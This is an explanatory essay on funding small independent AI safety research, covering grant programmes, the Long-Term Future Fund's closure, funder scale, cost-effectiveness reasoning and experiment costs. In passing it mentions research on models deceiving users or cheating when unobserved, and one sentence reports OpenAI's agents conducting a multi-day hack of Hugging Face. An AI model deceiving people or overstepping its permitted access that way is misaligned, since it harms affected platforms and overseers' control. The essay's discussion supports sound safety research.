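# Funding small, independent AI safety research: cost-effectiveness and infrastructure grants

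## Independent safety researchers and the grants that support them

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence systems could cause serious harm and what might prevent it. Much of it is experimental. A researcher tests whether a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, will deceive a user, help with a cyberattack or cheat on a task when nobody is checking. Then the researcher changes something in the model's training and tests again. Other work is mathematical, or measures what current models can do in order to forecast what later ones will do.

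The companies that build the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have their own safety teams. Other researchers work in universities, government bodies and nonprofit laboratories, and sometimes at home. Applications to the Alignment Project, a grant programme for research on making AI systems act as people intend, give some idea of how many there are. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, received more than 800 applications for the first round, from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and announced 60 grantees.

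OpenAI put $7.5 million into the Alignment Project, and its reasons, reported in Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, are a fair summary of the case for outside work. Companies are best placed to run experiments that need huge computing resources and the newest models, but outsiders can follow ideas that fit no company's plans, including ideas that would still matter if today's dominant methods stopped working at larger scale. The project's awards typically run from £50,000 to £1 million. Independent researchers, who work outside any company, university or established institute, often have a good deal less.

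### What a researcher has to pay for

A laboratory gives its researchers a salary, a desk, access to a computing cluster and the support of a finance department. Independent researchers have to find these one at a time, often from different funders.

A million dollars pays for roughly ten person-years of independent research and career changes, or about $100,000 per person-year. A grant that covers a researcher's living costs for a fixed period is called a *stipend*. For example, the Generator Residency in Berkeley, listed in New_ Public's *Bulletin Board* in November 2026, pays $8,500 a month for three months. Its residents are generalists who try to bring more people into AI safety, so not all of them will be doing research.

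Researchers also need compute, which is processing time on the specialised chips (GPUs) that train and run AI models. They can pay for it in cash or receive it as credits, meaning prepaid use of a company's machines or models. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), the AI company Thinking Machines offered up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its service for training models further, to people who do safety research on open-weight models. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so outside researchers can alter the model and see what changes, which they couldn't do if they could only send it questions. For example, the company suggests training a model to be better at cyber defence, such as finding and patching security holes, while improving its skill at attack as little as possible.

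Most of the strongest models are not open, and researchers who use them in experiments must pay the developer for the text they send and receive. Some funders will cover this cost. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of funders in the field, Mercor has set aside $5 million for safety research, including researchers' time and model access. Mercor, a company that supplies human experts to AI developers, pays only the researcher's institution, which must be in the United States or Britain, so someone working alone would need to find an institution first.

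Software that is free to use often still costs money to maintain. Inspect Evals, an open collection of ready-made tests for AI models, received $10,000 in October 2025 through Manifund, a platform where people post projects publicly and donors fund them. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offered office space and compute as well as grant money at hubs in San Francisco and Berlin. Applicants could ask for all of these or only what they needed, and the institute gave priority to people who would work at a hub in person.

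Many philanthropic funders can give only to charitable work, and an individual researcher is not a charity. The usual solution is fiscal sponsorship, in which an existing charity receives the money and takes legal responsibility for how the researcher spends it. Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* explains how one new funding platform handles this. The platform's staff decide whether an individual's work counts as charitable and, if it does, provide the sponsorship. Some of the platform's funders can also pay for non-charitable work. Applicants may live anywhere, but the staff warn that getting money to Russia or India is close to impossible, so even a good proposal from either country may go unfunded.

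An *infrastructure grant* provides research resources, such as compute, model access, software tools and workspace, either directly, as with the Tinker credits, or through money to buy them. Such a grant does not cover the researcher's living expenses, although real awards, including Mercor's, often cover both. A *small grant* is, by convention, one below about $150,000, and many are much smaller. In December 2025, for example, one project received $24,000 through Manifund to study how to isolate knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons inside language models.

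### How funders think about value

Suppose a fund has $1 million and ranks its applications from best to worst, and the top forty use up the money. The forty-first is the fund's *marginal grant*, the one a new donation would help pay for. The fund's best grant, or even its average one, is therefore a poor guide to what that donation will do.

The same reasoning applies within a single project. In *Lightcone Commons*, the July 2026 post that launched the platform, the programmer Oliver Habryka asks funders to imagine spending their money in sequence. They fund the project they rate highest until another dollar there would do no more good than a dollar to the next project, then fund both, and continue until the money runs out. A researcher's first $5,000 of compute may make an experiment possible, while the next $5,000 may only narrow its error bars slightly.

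*Counterfactual impact* is the difference between what happened with a grant and what would have happened without it. If a researcher uses $20,000 of computing credits to write an excellent paper, but a university would have lent the same machines for free, the counterfactual impact of the credits is close to zero. It is hard to measure because nobody can observe what would have happened without the grant. Funders usually have to guess it from what applicants say about their other options, which applicants have a reason to understate.

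*Hits-based giving* means accepting that most grants will achieve little, because a few large successes are expected to justify the cost of all of them. A funder might make twenty grants of $25,000, see nineteen lead nowhere, and still be content if the twentieth produced a finding worth more than the whole $500,000. The idea comes from venture capital. It makes a fund's record hard to assess, because a long list of failures could result from either the strategy or bad judgement. Telling the two apart requires many grants and some way to value the successes.

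### The Long-Term Future Fund

For years the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was one of the main places where individuals could apply for funding. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity central to a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, started the fund in 2017, when few other funders were making grants in AI safety. Its remit was the long-run future of humanity in general, but in its later years most of the money went to reducing risks from AI. The people who chose the grants mostly did so part-time, alongside jobs in research or running organisations, because the fund wanted the judgement of people who did the same kind of work as the applicants.

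The early rounds were small and somewhat improvised. According to *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019), the managers took applications for about a month, then reopened them for another two weeks after receiving an unexpected donation of about $715,000. Through voting and debate, they chose grants worth $923,150, which the Centre still had to check against its charitable purposes.

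A few years later the fund was giving out far more. Between January 2022 and April 2023 it paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants, an average of about $37,000 each, according to the payout report by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues. The managers accepted half of the applications they evaluated in full, or 37.4% counting those they rejected at first sight. Fifty-two grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, asked the fund not to describe their grants in public, which makes the results of those grants harder to trace.

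The LTFF was also not fully separate from the field's largest funder, Coefficient Giving, known until recently as Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy gave money to EA Funds, the part of the Centre that housed the LTFF, and at one point the LTFF's chair was also on Open Philanthropy's staff. The *EA Funds organisational update* describes plans for the two organisations to move further apart and for the chair to step down.

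In total, the LTFF made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, or about $43,000 each. It gave around $5–6 million a year through 2024, but the public database that Manifund consulted lists only 20 grants for 2025, worth $1.2 million. EA Funds announced the closure in August 2026. The outgoing managers thought they had more useful things to do with their time, and other funders had by then built programmes for similar applicants. There were also legal reasons, since the need for a legal home causes problems for funders as well as researchers. Grants to individuals, to for-profit companies and to work close to politics took up a disproportionate share of the managers' time and exposed the Centre to risk, and these were often the grants the managers liked best.

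### What came after

EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund on the day it closed the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). The new fund covers technical AI safety and AI governance, and it began with about $1 million, most of it left over from the LTFF. Its full-time head, Lowe Lundin, previously ran an AI grantmaking programme at another foundation. Grants are typically below $150,000 and rarely above $300,000. EA Funds argues that a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot project happens, and that many large institutions don't make grants that small.

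It is unclear how well the new fund chooses grants. As of 1 November 2026, Manifund could find no public record of any grant from it, though its first quarterly report was not due until the end of the year. The charity evaluator behind Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* had relied on the LTFF for its recommendations since a 2023 review. It has not extended that trust to the new fund, which has different managers and a somewhat different remit.

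Most of the LTFF's remaining money, around $2.8 million, was to go to existing applicants, largely through Lightcone Commons, a platform that holds no money of its own. Donors bring their budgets, evaluators recommend projects, and software divides the cost when several donors want to fund the same project. Suppose one donor has $1 million and would give a project up to $100,000, while another has $3 million and would give up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 in proportion to their budgets, paying $25,000 and $75,000, and the second donor pays the last $50,000 alone. Donors also pay a 5% fee.

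Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15–25 million. By November the estimate had risen to about $45 million, and Lightcone Commons has since announced that the round's grants are decided. Even the lower figure would have been several times what the LTFF gave in a normal year, although the platform is open to large organisations as well as individuals.

The biggest change in the number of grants came from BlueDot Impact, which began as a training organisation for people entering AI safety. According to Manifund, it had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million by 1 November 2026, nearly all of them that year. That is more grants than the LTFF made in its nine years. BlueDot's grants averaged about $7,200, and some were for biosecurity.

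### The scale of the large funders

These sums are all small next to Coefficient Giving's. The foundation, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts the total at $351 million for 2025 and on course to exceed $1 billion for 2026. In August 2026, the foundation committed $352 million, about ten times what the LTFF gave away in its entire existence.

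The table uses the estimates Manifund compiled for AI safety giving. The totals overlap a little because some funders give through others. The average grant is the 2025 total divided by the number of grants.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Grants in 2025 | Average grant | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | 232 | $1.8 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation (the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI) | none | none | – | $250 million |
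| Longview Philanthropy (adviser to wealthy donors) | $60 million | – | – | $200 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (mainly Jaan Tallinn's money) | $35 million | 88 | $400,000 | $64 million |
| Manifund | $6 million | 144 | $42,000 | $8 million |
| LTFF, then Transformative AI Fund | $1.2 million | 20 | $60,000 | $4 million |

Manifund's total for Coefficient Giving is higher than the foundation's own because Manifund counted every grant in two of the foundation's public lists, which also include grants outside technical safety, security and field-building.

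The foundation is also deliberately making larger grants. Its biggest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. The same money would have paid for about 3,700 grants of the LTFF's average size. It's far from obvious which would have been the better use of the money, or whether 3,700 projects worth funding exist. Lightcone Commons tells prospective donors that many of the most effective grants are small. If that is right, the cheapest kind of help, such as a few thousand dollars of compute for someone who already has the skills and the time, might be among the most cost-effective in the field. It remains an open question whether a dollar spent on small grants, especially for infrastructure, buys more safety knowledge than a dollar spent otherwise.

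## The argument for small grants and the dispute over whether money is short

The case for small grants rests on four premises:

1. Some experiments that teach researchers a lot about AI safety cost little to run.
2. Lack of money is what stops people from running them.
3. Companies and large funders would not produce the same work anyway.
4. Funders can pick good projects at a cost that is small beside the grant.

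If all four are true, a dollar spent on small grants should buy more safety knowledge than a dollar spent on larger ones.

If any one of these premises is false, the argument fails. Suppose a researcher asks for $5,000 of compute to test whether a popular training method makes models less honest. If experiments of that size can't settle anything, the grant produces a weak result, even if the researcher badly needed the money. If the researcher already has $5,000 to spare, or has no time to do the work, the grant changes nothing. If a team at Anthropic is about to publish the same finding, the grant only makes it available a few weeks sooner. And if the funder spends forty hours on the decision, at $100 an hour, deciding costs $4,000 and the experiment costs $9,000 in total.

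The losses also multiply. If half the grants go to people who would have found the money elsewhere, and someone else would have done half of the remaining work, only a quarter of the money makes a difference. Even a fund with no such losses would have to show that large grants do worse. That isn't obvious, since a research group with $20 million can run experiments that no number of $5,000 grants would pay for.

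Later sections examine whether informative experiments are cheap and whether it is also cheap to choose among them. The other two premises depend on what funders and companies are already doing, and well-informed people disagree about both.

### The gap below the large funders

In late 2024 the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) argued that someone had to pay for the researchers whom large funders missed. They said most major funders had minimum grant sizes in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. Some took applications only at certain times or wanted a long track record, and many were wary of bad publicity. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, tended to make AI safety grants between the high hundreds of thousands and the low millions of dollars. Manifund would list small projects, but there was no guarantee that a donor would look at any particular one.

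So a researcher who needed $40,000 to follow up a promising result had few places to ask. The managers tried to work out what it would take to fund such people, starting from $1 million a year, enough for about ten person-years of work. Half might support five to ten people who were training or changing careers, and the other half two to five full-time independent researchers. The managers called this a minimum viable scale, and thought it was arguably too small. They also acknowledged that the same $1 million would buy at least 200,000 anti-malaria bednets.

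This was a fundraising appeal, and the managers acknowledged that a complete case would need cost-effectiveness estimates and comparisons with other funders. Their best evidence concerned MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors. More than two-thirds of a typical cohort applied to the LTFF, many with competitive applications. These people had some training and could do useful research straight away if somebody paid them, so money was probably their main constraint.

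The Alignment Project, the British-led grant programme, provides similar evidence. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* (2026) describes the company's $7.5 million contribution as a way to fund more projects that reviewers had already vetted. If that is accurate, the programme had approved good work that it couldn't yet afford. Most of these grants were not small, though, since awards could reach £1 million.

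The large funders still mostly ignore small requests. In autumn 2026, for example, Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* invited proposals on how countries other than the United States and China could make AI safer. It offered around $10 million, with most grants between $100,000 and $2 million. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* (2026), Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind is seeking founders for new safety organisations and offers up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation around it.

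Someone who needs $7,000 today is much better placed to get it than in 2024, because organisations other than the LTFF now offer more small grants. The LTFF's managers predicted in 2024 that most attempts to replace their fund would fail early or turn out narrower than planned. Less than two years later they closed the fund, partly because other organisations had built programmes for similar applicants. BlueDot Impact, for example, now makes fast grants to individuals and new projects.

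The managers' pessimism had some basis, however. When the first Alignment Project grants came out in February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute promised in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* that applications for the next round would open that summer. Its website for the programme, *The Alignment Project*, now says that applications are closed and that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely. The programme had turned away more than 700 applicants in the first round, and any who were waiting for the second had to look elsewhere.

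### Founders, grantmakers and judgement

Other people in the field think that money is plentiful and that something else, such as founders, is scarce. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (2025), the head of Coefficient Giving's AI governance and policy team wrote that most activities that would make advanced AI go better have no significant project behind them, mainly because funders don't receive promising applications. For instance, nobody was building enough tools to verify that countries were keeping to an AI treaty, or to detect dangerous behaviour by AI systems already in use.

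In response, the foundation's staff decide what organisation ought to exist, search for a person who could run it, and persuade that person to take the money. This uses far more staff time than reading applications, so the foundation set out to hire recruiters and offered $5,000 to anyone who referred a successful candidate. Coefficient Giving reported that by September 2026 there were still more promising projects than people to work on them.

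EA Funds, which runs the new Transformative AI Fund, agrees that founders are scarce but thinks money is part of the reason. Starting an organisation usually means months of uncertain fundraising, which a would-be founder has to weigh against a safe job, so more people would try if early money were reliable. For this reason, the fund thinks a first $25,000 often decides whether a pilot goes ahead. It also prefers open applications, because a funder who starts with a list of organisations that should exist will miss ideas that aren't on it.

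MATS is the usual example of early funding in this field. It began as a student side project and received its first Open Philanthropy grant, of $250,000, in 2019. The first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now takes around 100 people at a time and reports that about 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security. But $250,000 is well above the usual limit for a small grant. People also remember MATS because it succeeded, and nobody can count the projects that never started for lack of $25,000 or say how good they would have been.

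A shortage of founders matters less for the smallest grants, because a person who wants to run one experiment on an open-weight model doesn't have to start an organization, hire anyone or find an office.

Grantmakers are also scarce. In March 2026 a former Coefficient Giving grantmaker estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants, but stressed that this was a twenty-minute guess. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a recruiting post from May by a team leader at Coefficient Giving, estimates that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. It adds that if the foundation hires one fewer person, that money usually sits in an account for another year. The foundation had already closed one open call for proposals to free up staff,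 and it extended the application deadline for the jobs because too few people applied.

These numbers also help explain why large funders avoid small grants. A grantmaker who directs $30 million in 1,800 working hours moves almost $17,000 an hour. At that rate, a $25,000 grant justifies about an hour and a half of attention. At $100 million a year, it justifies 27 minutes, which is very little time to judge an unknown researcher's first project. A small grant that did ten times as much good per dollar would justify ten times as long, but the grantmaker would have to read the application carefully to know it was that good. The gap in small grants is therefore largely due to the shortage of grantmakers.

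Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, doubted that the money had to sit idle. In a comment on the recruiting post, he named five organisations that could put another $10 million to good use, including MATS and two groups that test AI models for dangerous behaviour, Apollo and METR. He also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which hires people, sometimes including him, for a month or two to direct millions of dollars using fairly simple judgements about which groups seem good and underfunded. He argued that Coefficient Giving should be able to do the same if this approach works, and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund should stop if it does harm.

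The team leader replied that a good organisation can lack money for several reasons. It may be looking for other funders to depend less on Coefficient Giving. It may be able to use more money, but not well enough to clear the foundation's *funding bar*, the lowest assessed quality at which a funder still makes a grant. Its plans may also have grown since its last grant, and the staff can't reassess every grantee every few months. Other organisations are still in the queue to be assessed.

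That answer is reasonable, but it also lends a lot of support to the case for small grants. A researcher waiting for a funder to review an application has no money, however much the funder has. A donor who reads the application and sends $10,000 has solved that problem, while the same $10,000 added to Coefficient Giving's budget would do almost nothing. As Coefficient Giving's technical safety team tripled, its grants grew from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025, and staff estimated that impact per dollar stayed about the same, so good projects must have been waiting for someone to look at them.

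Small-grant funders are also short of staff time. In mid-2026 Manifund counted about 70 full-time staff working on AI safety at Coefficient Giving, and about one each at Manifund, BlueDot Impact and the LTFF. Giving the smaller funders more money only helps if they have time to choose grants well, or if quick choices turn out to be nearly as good as slow ones.

Caleb Parikh, who led the LTFF, doubts that a shortage of evaluators' time is the biggest obstacle to spending billions of dollars well. Parikh is more worried about whether the field can notice important, underrated considerations and act on them. Parikh thinks full-time grantmaking isn't a good way to develop that judgement, which is why the LTFF relied on part-time managers.

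Parikh does think dedicated staff help a great deal in working through small grants, so the disagreement with Coefficient Giving is narrower than it looks. The point about judgement can be used to argue both for and against small grants. Small grants let many people follow hunches that no committee shares, and some of those people may notice what everyone else has missed. But a fund whose managers can't tell which considerations matter will have trouble picking the right hunches to support.

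### Politics as a better use of the money

A more radical objection is that research is the wrong place for large sums. Only a few thousand people work on AI risk, so research can't absorb billions of dollars, while advertising, lobbying and election campaigns can because those industries already exist. Some campaigners add that safety research achieves little without new laws, since AI companies are free to ignore the results. In 2025 the AI industry spent $105 million on lobbying the US federal government, while the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, spent $310,000.

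That comparison is already somewhat out of date. Anthropic alone has given $40 million this year to Public First Action, a group that advocates AI safeguards, as Canelakes reported in *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026). Laws also depend on research, because a law that makes companies test their models for deception is only as good as the tests. Some of those tests may come from cheap outside work.

The objection is harder to dismiss when the donor is an individual. Foundations can't contribute to political campaigns, as Benjamin Todd pointed out in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now* (2025). In September 2026 Astral Codex Ten said that billionaires had most of the obvious causes covered, but that some partisan organisations, and especially candidates, needed small donors because they can't take certain kinds of institutional money. A person with $5,000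 can therefore give to a candidate, which Coefficient Giving can't do even with $1 billion. For that person, a campaign contribution may be the best alternative to a small research grant, and nobody has a good way to compare the two.

### Two to five times as cost-effective

The largest funder, Coefficient Giving, has argued that other donors' money achieves more per dollar than its own. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), its appeal to wealthy donors, says that when such donors asked for advice, it could typically recommend projects it believed were two to five times as cost-effective as its own marginal AI safety grants. Most of the money for its grants comes from Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation.

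It gave four reasons. Good Ventures chooses not to fund some excellent projects, including some conservative groups that work on AI policy. Policy groups also benefit from having varied funders, since a European group is more persuasive in Europe with European money behind it. Independent donors can correct the foundation's mistakes. It admitted, for example, that it had been slow to see that progress in AI was making technical safety research more valuable, and it was glad that a smaller fund had been paying for some of that work in the meantime. Lastly, the whole field was short of money. Philanthropists gave roughly $9–15 billion to limiting climate change in 2023, about twenty times what they gave to AI safety and security in 2024.

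Having a variety of funders can also produce a kind of matching. Some organisations want Good Ventures to provide only a minority of their budget, or some other fixed share, so a dollar from a new donor lets them accept about one more dollar from Good Ventures. Good Ventures would otherwise have spent that dollar on something else, so the match less than doubles the value of the gift. If Good Ventures' marginal grant does one unit of good per dollar and the organisation does *v* units, the donor's dollar produces *v*. The matching dollar produces another *v* but gives up one unit elsewhere, so the total is 2*v* − 1. If *v* is 1, the matching adds nothing. For the total to reach the foundation's range of two to five, the organisation has to be between 1.5 and 3 times as good as the marginal grant, compared with two to five times as good without matching.

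The foundation published no calculation behind its range, and it was trying to attract donors. Still, funders don't often say in public that their own marginal grants are several times worse than grants others could make, so the claim deserves some weight. But it is weak evidence for small research grants, because the foundation was addressing people who give at least $250,000 a year and its examples were mostly about policy.

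Todd's list of work that the foundation was funding only partly or not at all in early 2025 is also mostly about politics and institutions. It includes more than twenty think tanks outside the United States that don't want to look as if they answer to an American funder. The item closest to small grants is agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals and make decisions. Most of that work fell below the foundation's bar, but it needs little equipment, so a donor who disagreed with the foundation could support it cheaply.

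Coefficient Giving's spending has roughly tripled since the year of that appeal, and other funders have grown too. Manifund's estimates of AI safety giving in 2026 add up to more than $1.5 billion, so if climate giving has stayed level, it is now at most six to ten times as large.

The effect on the two-to-five range is less clear, because it is a ratio. If Coefficient Giving has started funding weaker projects, its marginal grant has got worse, and the projects it can't fund look better by comparison even though they haven't changed. If it has kept finding equally good projects by hiring more people to look for them, as its technical team seems to have done in 2025, its marginal grant is about as good as before.

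The need for other funders may even have grown. If Coefficient Giving raises its offer to a policy group from $1 million to $3 million, a group that wants no more than half its budget from the foundation has to raise $3 million elsewhere instead of $1 million. In May 2026, the foundation's recruiting post still described money from other sources as scarcer than its own. For such policy groups, an advantage of two to five times may still be about right. For ordinary technical research, the advantage has probably shrunk because several other funders are now competing to fund it.

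### Money that has not arrived yet

Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimates that wealth from leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to what people intend to give, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). The widely read estimate covers all causes, but even a small share of that money would be a lot for AI safety.

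This leads to another argument for small grants, based on *absorptive capacity*, the amount of money a field can spend well. Large donations need organisations to receive them, and organisations take time to hire people and make plans. EA Funds argues that somebody should therefore pay for many new, small projects now, so that some are ready for large grants when the money arrives. Coefficient Giving has sped up its own spending for much the same reason. It thinks money an organisation receives today is worth more than money that arrives in two years.

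Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, and a few days later Canelakes estimated the value of the company's charitable plans. The company has put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion, into its own fund. With the shares that employees have pledged and those the company will add to match them, the total came to about $144 billion. One per cent of that is $1.44 billion, close to what all of the field's funders together expect to give in 2026. The seven founders have separately promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the initial offering price.

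Little of this money can be donated soon. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait up to a year. The company's fund has no timetable. Employees often give through donor-advised funds, accounts that give donors an immediate tax benefit and let them recommend grants later. The law doesn't require these accounts to pay out anything in a given year. The founders' promises aren't legally binding. Nobody knows how much will go to AI safety, and charities working on global poverty and animal welfare are preparing for the same windfall.

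The amounts also depend on the share price. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose something like 80% of their value within two years. One person replied that Claude had estimated 10%, but that they would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who already fund much of the field, are also heavily exposed to AI companies, so a crash could reduce existing and new funding at the same time.

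In 2022 a fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX suddenly added a great deal of money to AI safety, and people left their jobs to start safety projects. FTX collapsed a few months later. Funding fell back to roughly its earlier level, but more people were now competing for it, and funders raised their standards.

How much this matters depends on what the grant is for. A $25,000 grant to start an organisation is partly a bet that somebody will fund its second and third years. The grant could return many times its value if the new money comes, but otherwise the founder may have given up a job for nothing. A $5,000 compute grant pays for an experiment that will produce a result whatever happens to Anthropic's shares. Increasing the field's capacity to absorb new money is therefore a good reason to fund pilots, but has little to do with compute for a single paper.

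### Independence from the companies

The remaining premise is that companies and large funders wouldn't produce the same work anyway. The LTFF's managers thought that outsiders could at least criticise AI companies, which the companies' employees find difficult. AI companies pay for a large share of technical safety research through their own teams. Their employees are unlikely to attack them in public, and outsiders who hope to work for them one day may also hold back. The managers wanted at least one funder to act as a counterweight, although they thought the LTFF was far too small to do this.

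They also worried about the other big funders, many of whom have investments in AI companies or are friends with the people who run them. Moskovitz, for example, was an early investor in Anthropic. KSL reported that he and Tuna moved that stake into a nonprofit last year to avoid profiting from it personally. This addresses the personal incentive, but they could still have less to give if AI companies lost value. Money from Anthropic's employees would pose a similar problem, since they will be giving away shares in the company that their grantees may need to criticise.

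The counterweight argument is also about what outsiders can study. OpenAI accepts that they can pursue ideas that fit no company's plans, and it thinks the big laboratories have no particular advantage in many kinds of useful research.

The Alignment Project's first grants include examples of such work. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are using the theory of incentives to design rules for AI systems, and studying what happens when designers deliberately make a system forget things, which they can't do with people. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. With current methods, it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions a model will settle on. Their method might make the result easier to predict and steer.

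These projects support the case for small grants by suggesting that companies leave useful subjects alone, but they also weaken it by suggesting that large funders will pay for work on those subjects. The recipients are professors at well-known universities, with awards of £50,000 or more. A researcher with no institution would have had more trouble getting into the programme, although it was willing to consider very unusual ideas.

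Companies also provide some of the money, so a sceptic could question the independence of research meant to act as a check on them. The project launched in July 2025 with over £15 million from backers that included Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. Another £12 million in February 2026 brought the total to £27 million. OpenAI provided £5.6 million of the new money, about a fifth of the whole fund, and Microsoft also joined.

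OpenAI replies that its money doesn't create a new selection process or influence the existing one. The dates support this, at least for the first round. OpenAI announced its contribution on February 19, as Business Today reported, and the first 60 grants were public a day later, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026). By then reviewers had already assessed the proposals. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, controls the selection. The advisers it lists include Yoshua Bengio, a prominent computer scientist who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI, and Buck Shlegeris, who runs the nonprofit Redwood Research.

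The reply doesn't address what applicants do before selection. If they know that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all pay into a fund, some may propose projects that are less awkward for those companies, even if OpenAI influences no funding decisions. There is no evidence that this happened in the first round, but it would be very difficult to detect.

The OpenAI Safety Fellowship gives the company a more direct role. OpenAI (2026) announced the programme for outside researchers in April, and it runs from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027. Fellows work closely with OpenAI mentors, and the company sets the priority areas, which include safety evaluation, privacy and the oversight of AI agents. Fellows receive a monthly stipend, compute and optional desks in Berkeley, but no access to OpenAI's internal systems. By the end, they are expected to produce a substantial piece of work such as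 a paper or a dataset.

Under this last condition, a fellow can test the models that OpenAI sells but can't see how the company trains them or what it withholds. Much of the most useful criticism would need that information. So fellows have some of the disadvantages of working for a company, such as a mentor on its payroll, without the main advantage of access to inside information.

The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) noted that the announcement came hours after *The New Yorker* reported that OpenAI had dissolved two of its safety teams. One of them, the superalignment team, was set up in 2023 to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's computing power over four years, but the team lasted less than a year. A successor team closed in February 2026 after 16 months. The Next Web described the fellowship as sending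 outsiders to work on safety at arm's length instead of rebuilding the internal teams.

If OpenAI is doing less of this work itself, an outside researcher is less likely to duplicate it, which makes independent grants more valuable. But the fellowship is also a competing source of funding for the same people, as are Thinking Machines' computing credits for safety research. A donor who pays for a robustness experiment that OpenAI or Thinking Machines would have supported anyway mostly saves that company money. A donation achieves more when it funds a project that no company would want to pay for, such as an investigation of the company's own failures.

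But small grants may not be the best way to pay for such investigations. When OpenAI's agents carried out a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research helped conduct an independent inquiry. Coefficient Giving's staff recently recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years. Researchers with that much support can risk annoying an AI company, whereas a researcher on a three-month stipend will soon need another income, and AI companies are among the most likely employers.

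## What safety experiments cost and which findings came cheaply

The case for small grants depends on some informative experiments being cheap. An experiment's main costs are labour, compute, model access and data. Labour is the time people spend designing the experiment, writing the code and interpreting the results.

Data can be expensive when people have to write or label it, but safety researchers often reuse public datasets or have a language model write new ones. Generating the scenarios for *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a study of whether language models are honest when they haggle, cost about $50.

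Labour is usually the largest cost by far. At $100,000 per person-year, three months of one researcher's time costs $25,000, while everything else can come to less than $100. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), a comparison of ways to train models to recognise unsafe prompts, lists a total compute cost of $88.60 for 109 hours on rented graphics cards, including pilots, setup and follow-ups, which is less than the cost of two hours of the researcher's time.

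### Three common designs at current prices

The simplest experiment is to send a commercial model thousands of questions and count how often it misbehaves. Companies charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and output (what the model writes) costs more than input (what the researcher sends). The prices in the table come from OpenAI's developer price list and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The table assumes a short question takes 500 tokens of input and 500 of output. The last column is for agents, models that carry out a task over many steps. Its token counts come from *Risky-Bench* (2026), a safety test in which 1,000 tasks of about 20 turns each used roughly 100 million tokens of input and 50 million of output.

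| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | 10,000 short questions | 1,000 agent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $3 | $35 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | $60 | $700 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $240 | $2,800 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $300 | $3,500 |

Actual costs are of the same order of magnitude. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) ran 51,906 trials on 25 models for $1,950. Anthropic's models accounted for 18% of the trials and 53% of the cost. *Risky-Bench* reports a cost of about $1,500 for seven agents, although the token counts and prices it lists give a total of about $2,400.

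Another common design is fine-tuning, or training an existing model further. Researchers usually do this with LoRA, which leaves the original model alone and trains a small add-on called an adapter. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), a study of how misbehaviour gets into models through training data, one such run took 20 to 75 minutes on a single high-end chip. Most single H100 chips rent for $2 to $7 an hour, with a median of about $3.39, according to a cloud vendor's price guide, *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026). At those prices, one run costs roughly 70 cents to $9.

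A proper experiment needs many runs. Training four models on five datasets, three times each, takes sixty runs, which would cost about $70 to $250 at the median price. The answers also need grading, which another model now usually does. If each of the sixty trained models gives 960 answers, grading them would cost about $9 with GPT-6 Luna or $170 with GPT-6 Sol, assuming 1,000 tokens of input and 100 of output per answer.

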